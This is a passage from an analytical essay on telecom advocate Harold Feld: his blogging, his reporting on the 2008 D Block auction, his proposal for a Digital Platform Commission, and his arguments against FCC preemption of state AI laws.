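A better objection is that sellers have found ways to earn trust. The Mercatus Center's *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms* argues that online reputation systems solve the lemons problem. One of Feld's readers similarly commented that manufacturers now certify used cars and the dealer CarMax lets buyers return them, though both cost more. These remedies work for cars because drivers soon learn what they have bought and can warn others. Privacy ratings can't rely on such experience,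 so outside experts would have to inspect the companies. Feld concedes that an honest firm, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, might win people's trust anyway, but he compares counting on this to planning for retirement with lottery tickets. That is weaker than his subtitle's claim that the market "can't" solve the problem without regulation.

His inference about demand is sound but narrow. One would expect poor sales if people don't care about privacy, but also if they care and don't believe the promises, so sales alone can't show which is true. *Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy* (2020), a law journal article, likewise treats "misaligned demand signals" as a reason markets in personal information may produce the wrong innovations. But showing that people do value privacy takes separate evidence, and Feld's is mixed, since he cites surveys in which most consumers don't mind trading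 some information for free services. A cleaner test would offer people privacy they could verify and see how many paid for it.

Feld also mixes a second argument with Akerlof's. He says that protecting oneself is pointless because the data will leak anyway, through a broadband provider or a breach like the one at the credit bureau Equifax. That would be true even if every buyer could identify the honest companies. Reliable certification might restore trust, but it would do little for someone whose data leaks through a company she never chose. Only rules that bind all the companies would help her, so this argument makes a stronger case for legislation than the lemons model does.

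Feld stopped after more than 5,000 words, before explaining Akerlof's solution. He promised it for another post, but the archive has no obvious sequel. States passed laws letting car buyers return lemons, as Hahn and Passell (2011) note in *Privacy and the Invisible Hand*, but nobody can take back data that a company has already sold.

### Friends and enemies

In 2007 Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois praised Feld and the blog for helping people understand how FCC decisions affect communities. Public Knowledge quotes Durbin in its biography of Feld. Feld says that law review articles, the press and Wikipedia have cited the blog, but he doesn't list the citations. He thinks reporters first noticed it in 2005, when he wrote up the Supreme Court argument in *Brand X*.

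His opponents noticed the blog too, and made angry calls to Andrew Jay Schwartzman, his boss at MAP, who treated it as Feld's own work and never tried to control it. The opponents had some reason to be wary, since Feld was commenting on proceedings in which he also represented a side. He knew he could go too far, and in February 2011 he published an apology to two industry associations for "Needless and Counterproductive Snark".

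### The Cyren Call affair

The blog's most visible effect came from a story about the D Block, the emergency-services licence that went unsold in the 700 MHz auction. The winner would have had to agree terms with the Public Safety Spectrum Trust, which held neighbouring frequencies for police and fire services. Cyren Call, chaired by Morgan O'Brien, a founder of the mobile carrier Nextel, advised the trust. Frontline Wireless, a start-up whose backers included a former FCC chairman, was the favourite to win, but it folded in January 2008, shortly before the bidding opened.

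That month Feld asked in a headline, *Did Morgan OBrien and Cyren Call Kill Frontline?* Anonymous sources had told him that O'Brien wanted $50 million a year for ten years to use the trust's spectrum, on top of the cost of the licence and of building the network. Feld explained that this could frighten investors because, if the winner and the trust failed to agree, the FCC could cancel the licence and charge the winner the difference between its bid and the next highest. A company that had bid $1.3 billion against a rival's $1 billion would owe $300 million and have no licence.

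Feld could not confirm the story on the record because auction rules barred the participants from talking, and he acknowledged that O'Brien might simply have opened with an aggressive figure that the investors misread. He also disclosed that he had opposed an earlier Cyren Call plan for free spectrum, that he was on sabbatical, and that he had not discussed the story with MAP.

When bidding closed in March, the best offer for the D Block was $472 million against a reserve price of $1.3 billion, Pinchefsky (2008) reported in *Ethical Concerns Swirl Around D Block Spectrum Auction*. Feld's spectrum coalition wrote to the FCC asking it to investigate. The coalition accused nobody of wrongdoing in the letter, according to eWEEK's *FCC to Investigate D-Block Auction*. Feld says on Wetmachine that he drafted the letter and had broken the story just ahead of a Dow Jones reporter. FCC chairman Kevin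 Martin soon referred the allegations to the agency's inspector general. Members of Congress were also demanding explanations for the failed sale, so an inquiry was likely anyway, but Feld had given investigators a specific meeting and sum to look into.

In April, once the auction rules allowed him to respond, O'Brien told RCR Wireless News in *Cyren Call* (2008) that anyone who said he had "demanded" a lease payment was lying. By Feld's account, though, O'Brien confirmed that the meeting had happened and that he had asked for $50 million a year as an opening position. Feld called this a "complete vindication" and wrote that the request had clearly been the last straw for Frontline.

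The inspector general, Kent Nilsson, interviewed Feld and three people from Frontline, and published his findings later that month. Urgent Communications' *Probe clears Cyren Call in D Block failure* reports his conclusion that Cyren Call had given its estimates in good faith and that they "by themselves had no deleterious effect on the auction". Bidders' other worries included the cost of a national network, the penalties for failing to reach a deal, and whether the business could make money. Frontline also feared crowding on the network. One of its engineers said Cyren Call had told him to expect nine million other emergency personnel on top of the three to four million first responders, which would leave less capacity for paying customers.

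Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Fierce Network's headline was *Lease payments tanked D Block auction*, while the FCC's *Daily Digest* (2008) said that the payments were "not the only factor". Nilsson's findings support the FCC's wording. He found that the payments were among bidders' worries, but not that Frontline would have gone ahead without them, which Feld's "last straw" claim requires.

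At the time, Feld called the inquiry thorough in *It's Nice When the FCC Listens Part II* and accepted that no one had broken the rules and that the lease payment was not a deal breaker. He concluded that the FCC should limit what each side could demand before offering the block again, because leaving everything to negotiation had scared bidders away.

Readers could account for Feld's interests because he had disclosed them, but they could not check a story based on anonymous sources. The inspector general checked it and confirmed the meeting and the approximate sum.

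Five years later, Feld wrote that the investigation was what he had always been proudest of on the blog. By then he was telling the story less carefully. He wrote that "everything we said that was bad turned out to be true", and that Cyren Call had ruined the original D Block bidding, which Nilsson had not found.

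## How did digital platforms and AI enter his work?

Feld began to focus on digital platforms in 2018. These are online services that connect many users with one another or with businesses, such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. In *Why Platform Regulation Is Both Necessary and Hard*, the first post of a series on Wetmachine, he argued that platforms had become a distinct sector and needed their own rules, just as telephone companies and broadcasters had theirs, in addition to the antitrust and consumer law that covers every business.

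In most of the post, Feld explained why the old rules don't easily fit digital platforms. A telephone company is a common carrier, so it must carry everyone's calls, even those of Nazis, and in return it isn't liable for what callers say. A broadcaster chooses what to air and is responsible for it. Facebook does some of both: it carries private messages and also decides what appears in a feed. Feld pointed out that a social network can't be a common carrier and also police hate speech. Even net neutrality has no simple counterpart in search, since people use a search engine because it ranks some sites above others.

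By then the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, had asked him to write about sector regulation, to go with its antitrust work. In Wetmachine's *I Accidentally Write A Book On How To Regulate Digital Platforms*, he recalls that he asked how comprehensive to be, was told "as comprehensive as possible", and wrote about 90,000 words. The institute and Public Knowledge released the book free in May 2019, with a foreword by Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality order.

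### What counts as a platform

In *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, Feld (2019) defines a digital platform by three features. People reach it over the internet. It serves at least two groups, and the public can join at least one of them and play several roles there, as a YouTube viewer can also upload videos. It therefore has strong network effects, meaning each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Netflix doesn't qualify because its subscribers only watch the programmes it supplies. In Wetmachine's *So What The Heck IS A Digital Platform?*, Feld calls it a "fancified cable programmer". The definition has no size requirement, so it covers Reddit as well as Facebook.

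Feld thought some rules should apply only to dominant companies, but that antitrust law was poor at identifying them online. It usually starts by defining a market and asking whether customers can switch. When Feld changed his home internet provider from Verizon to RCN, Verizon lost a customer. But when he watched *Doctor Who* on Twitch, he kept YouTube open in another window for the commercial breaks, so neither service lost him. He proposed measuring the "cost of exclusion" instead, which is how much a person or business loses by being shut out of a platform. A shop that makes most of its sales through Amazon could hardly survive a ban, whereas losing a small marketplace would barely hurt it. This approach avoids having to define a market, though a regulator would still have to decide how high the cost must be for a company to count as dominant.

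Many of the book's remedies come from telecom law. Platforms might have to let users take their data elsewhere, connect with rival services, or avoid discriminating against businesses that depend on them. In 2020, Feld developed one of these ideas into a draft statute, which he introduced in *An Ounce of Preventive Regulation is Worth a Pound of Antitrust* on Wetmachine. Phone companies learn about their rivals' customers when they connect calls, and the law limits how they may use that information. Feld wanted a similar rule for platforms such as Amazon, which faced accusations of using sellers' data to compete against them.

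### The starfish problem

Feld warns that breaking up big technology companies may just start the process again if the causes of their dominance remain. He compares the problem to starfish, some of which can regrow a whole body from a severed arm, and Public Knowledge lists his book with "Starfish Problems" in its subtitle.

Suppose a court splits a social network of 200 million people into two networks of 100 million. New users prefer the one where they are more likely to find their friends, so if one network happens to reach 110 million, it attracts more of them, and some users of the smaller one start to move. The gap can keep growing until one company has nearly everybody again. Connecting the two networks would weaken this effect, because a user of either could then reach people on both.

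Feld contrasted this with the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s, when officials could identify the local phone networks as the part that needed regulation and separate them from businesses like long distance that could be competitive. He didn't see where Google could be divided in the same way. Even AT&T's pieces later recombined, as two of the regional companies grew through mergers into today's AT&T and Verizon.

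Two months before Feld's book came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook. Advocates of breakups distrust regulation because a company that sells in a marketplace it runs will always have a reason to favour its own goods, and a regulator would have to watch it forever. They argue that separating the two businesses would remove that incentive. Feld replied that breakups are extremely hard to carry out and still need regulation afterwards, so Congress should start with rules on conduct and perhaps let the agency order a breakup as a last resort. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a breakup is enough, but it does less to address the fear that the regulator will go easy on the companies. Feld himself had accused the FCC of helping incumbents in the 2008 spectrum auction.

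Before Feld defined "platform," O'Connor and Schruers (2016) argued in *Against Platform Regulation* that nobody agrees on what the word means, so officials who regulate "platforms" may be confused or may want a term loose enough to extend their reach. Feld's definition answers much of this objection because it is precise enough to show that Netflix is not a platform. To those who warned of costs and unintended consequences, he said that refusing to act is also a choice. For example, health codes raise a new restaurant's costs, but without them more people get food poisoning.

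The comparison shows that cost alone can't settle the matter, but people agree less about what counts as harm from a platform than about what counts as food poisoning. Feld admitted that nobody yet knew which of his remedies Congress should adopt. He saw this as a reason to create an agency that could investigate and adjust its rules. His plan also required Congress to delegate large decisions to the agency, and the courts would soon make such delegation harder.

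### From the book to the Senate

Senator Michael Bennet introduced the first Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022. He and Senator Peter Welch reintroduced it in May 2023 with changes aimed at AI, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023). The new version clarified that "algorithmic process" includes content that algorithms generate, and it required some platforms to conduct audits and publish risk assessments. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) states in its findings that generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, could magnify the harms platforms already do.

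The proposed commission looks a lot like the FCC. A summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024) describes five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The bill also borrows the term "forbearance" from telecom law, where it means waiving duties, but here the commission could also expand its jurisdiction over a type of platform. Warren, a leading advocate of breakups, also proposed a regulator in 2023, when she and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham introduced a rival bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Neither bill advanced.

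Feld then turned to the agency's design. Public Knowledge held a workshop with outside experts in July 2024, and in April 2025 it released *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, a paper by Feld and the group's policy director, Lisa Macpherson. They propose an independent commission modelled on the FCC. The commission would write rules, do research and take companies to court itself, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces general antitrust and consumer law, would keep its powers.

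Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reported that workshop participants had considered other designs. Some thought an ordinary executive agency would move faster. Others suggested a research body that would set standards but not enforce them. They also disagreed about whether the commission or the FTC should handle privacy. When Prem Trivedi, a policy director at the think tank New America, discussed the finished paper, he still saw gaps on privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness, according to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025).

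The paper puts generative AI under the same commission as platforms. That may be practical, because several of the same companies lead in both, but it fits poorly with Feld's definition of a platform. A chatbot sold to subscribers resembles Netflix, with a supplier on one side and customers on the other. It is closer to a platform if outside developers can offer apps through it or advertisers can reach its users. A statute covering every chatbot would therefore need a separate definition of AI.

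### Two problems with copying the FCC

Clear definitions matter more since the *Loper Bright* ruling of 2024 ended judges' deference to agencies. The ruling strengthens Feld and Macpherson's argument that creating a new agency with a new statute is better than stretching an old law. It also limits what Congress can leave vague. The clause in Bennet's bill that lets the commission expand its own jurisdiction looks especially vulnerable to legal challenge.

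The other problem is that commissioners may not be independent of the president. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, allowed Congress to stop presidents from firing members of such commissions without good cause. President Trump fired two FTC commissioners anyway in March 2025. That September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists the challenges to *Humphrey's Executor* among the reasons to reconsider whether the agency should be a commission.

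Participants in the 2024 workshop thought commissions follow procedure most carefully when minority-party members are present. If the president can fire those members at will, a commission loses much of its advantage over an executive agency and is probably still slower. Six months after proposing a regulator modelled on the FCC, Feld told the Senate that Carr was using the FCC's powers to frighten broadcasters. A Digital Platform Commission could also be dangerous, because a similar chairman could put the same pressure on YouTube.

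### "Insanely boring technical" AI

Feld came to AI through telecom networks. Public Knowledge had worked on AI policy since 2018, but his colleague Ryan Clough wrote its paper on the subject that year. Feld set out his own approach on 13 July 2023, at a workshop that the FCC held with the National Science Foundation.

Less than eight months after ChatGPT's public release, Feld thought Washington was having an "uncanny valley freakout", a panic over machines that seem almost human. In *What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?*, he asked the audience to think instead about "insanely boring technical" AI, meaning tools that help radios share frequencies or that route traffic through a network. Rules written in response to a chatbot flirting with a user are unlikely to suit software that manages radio interference. This is a good reason to write separate rules, but it doesn't show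 that the fears about chatbots are wrong.

Feld proposed three jobs for the FCC. It should encourage new tools while keeping networks running, because hundreds of millions of people depend on them around the clock. It should make competing companies coordinate where necessary, for example by setting common standards or sharing information, because one network's failure can spread to others. And it should protect users and include them fairly from the design stage. For example, an AI system that directs traffic to avoid congestion could also favour the company's business partners, so Feld wanted engineers to design networks that make such abuse difficult.

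Two earlier mistakes supported his case. In the 2000s the FCC pushed GPS into mobile phones so that ambulances could find callers. Feld said nobody involved had thought about privacy, and apps later collected and sold people's locations. His account is overstated, because Congress had told phone companies in 1999 to get customers' consent before sharing the location of their calls, and phones would probably have acquired GPS for maps anyway. But the law didn't cover app makers, who barely existed, so the example does show how a privacy rule written for one kind of company can fail to cover kinds that emerge later.

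His second case, the phone companies' move to internet technology, fits better. As the companies made the change, they split their networks into parts that different firms ran. "Sunny day outages" followed, which were failures not caused by storms that could spread across several states and take hours or days to trace. No company was responsible for the whole network, and some no longer understood how their own worked. Feld said that "reckless cheerleaders" had kept the FCC from even studying the change, for fear of discouraging innovation, until the networks failed. AI tools could make networks even harder to understand, and he wanted the FCC to decide in advance who must find and fix the faults.

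### Can the FCC block state AI laws?

Two years later Feld argued that the FCC had too little power over AI to do what the administration wanted. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to look into whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Carr then suggested that the FCC might preempt some of them (displace them with federal law). He relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state and local rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications services. He also mentioned Section 332, which covers mobile services, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

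In Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, Feld argued that the FCC could not. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but state laws stand until Congress passes a law that displaces them. Congress can do this expressly or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. It can also authorise an agency to make rules that override conflicting state laws. No federal statute expressly preempts state AI laws, and the Communications Act preserves a role for the states, so Carr needed Congress to have given the FCC authority to make such rules.

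An agency can take that route only where it has power to regulate. Feld enjoyed the irony that the D.C. Circuit had thrown out Pai's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws because his FCC had given up its direct authority over broadband. If that limit applies to broadband, it is hard to see how the FCC can preempt state laws on the software that people reach through broadband.

Section 253 doesn't give the FCC the missing power. The statute protects the ability to provide a "telecommunications service", while Carr had spoken of laws that block "modern infrastructure". AI isn't a telecommunications service, and broadband hasn't been one since the Sixth Circuit's ruling in January 2025.

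That leaves ancillary authority, which the FCC had used to preempt state rules on internet calling. But when the FCC ordered makers of television sets to build in copy protection, the D.C. Circuit held that its authority covers the transmission of a signal and not what a device does afterwards. Feld thought this authority did not cover an AI model either. He went through the Act's other general powers and found none more promising. Section 706, which the FCC once used to support its broadband rules, was no help because Pai's FCC had decided that the section gave the agency no power.

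Feld went further and argued that AI may not even be an information service. Under the Act, such services work "via telecommunications", and AI now reaches people through broadband, which is itself an information service. This argument is clever but weak, because telecommunications means the transmission of data, whether or not anyone sells it separately, and broadband still depends on transmission. Feld's case doesn't depend on this argument, since the court's limits on ancillary authority apply either way.

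A bigger weakness is his claim that AI "doesn't touch a telecommunications service anywhere". In 2023 he had described AI tools that help run communications networks. If a state banned phone companies from using such tools, and the ban made it impossible to offer phone service, Section 253 might well apply. The FCC focused on this possibility in September 2025, when it asked whether state limits on AI were effectively prohibiting wireline phone service, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. But the power to strike down such a ban wouldn't extend to laws on deepfakes or chatbots for children. In a parallel notice on wireless networks, according to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), the FCC asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority, which suggests it wasn't confident it had that authority.

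### The fight over state laws

Twenty-three attorneys general, including those of Republican-led Utah and Tennessee, told the FCC in December 2025 that its inquiry went far beyond its authority and urged it not to issue any ruling against state AI laws (California Attorney General, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group, joined Free Press and another organisation in filing similar objections. The US Chamber of Commerce and the telecom trade group INCOMPAS supported the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

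On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The next day, Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr had promised to begin a proceeding. Carr later told lawmakers that he was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. By Feld's reasoning, the standard would fail for the same reason as Carr's first idea, because the FCC would need power over AI developers before it could make them report anything. The agency does not appear to have preempted any state AI law by early December 2026.

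Other parts of the government went further. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In July 2026 the five-seat FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which recounts these moves, left open at the end of November whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

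In 2025, Congress dropped a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The leading proposal in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a minimum standard, so that states could keep laws that protect people more.

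There is little public record of Feld's part in this year's debate. He attended a summit in February 2026 on a new regulator for AI and the technology industry, but the research agenda that came out of it doesn't attribute views to anyone. His colleague Nat Purser wrote Public Knowledge's March article on preemption, *Preemption Isn't Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI* (2026).

His 2019 book does address the main argument for overriding state laws, which is that companies need one national standard. Schruers, the critic of platform regulation from 2016, now heads a technology trade group and made that argument on a panel on 1 December. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he gave the example of state laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the data they could use to do so. Feld had written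 that people greatly exaggerate such conflicts, since federal and state regulators successfully shared control of the telephone system for a century. But regulators could divide much of that work between local and long-distance calls, whereas a developer usually trains one AI model for the whole country, so one state's rules on how to test it can affect users everywhere. The telephone precedent is more persuasive for laws on how people use AI, such as a ban on deepfakes in a state's elections.
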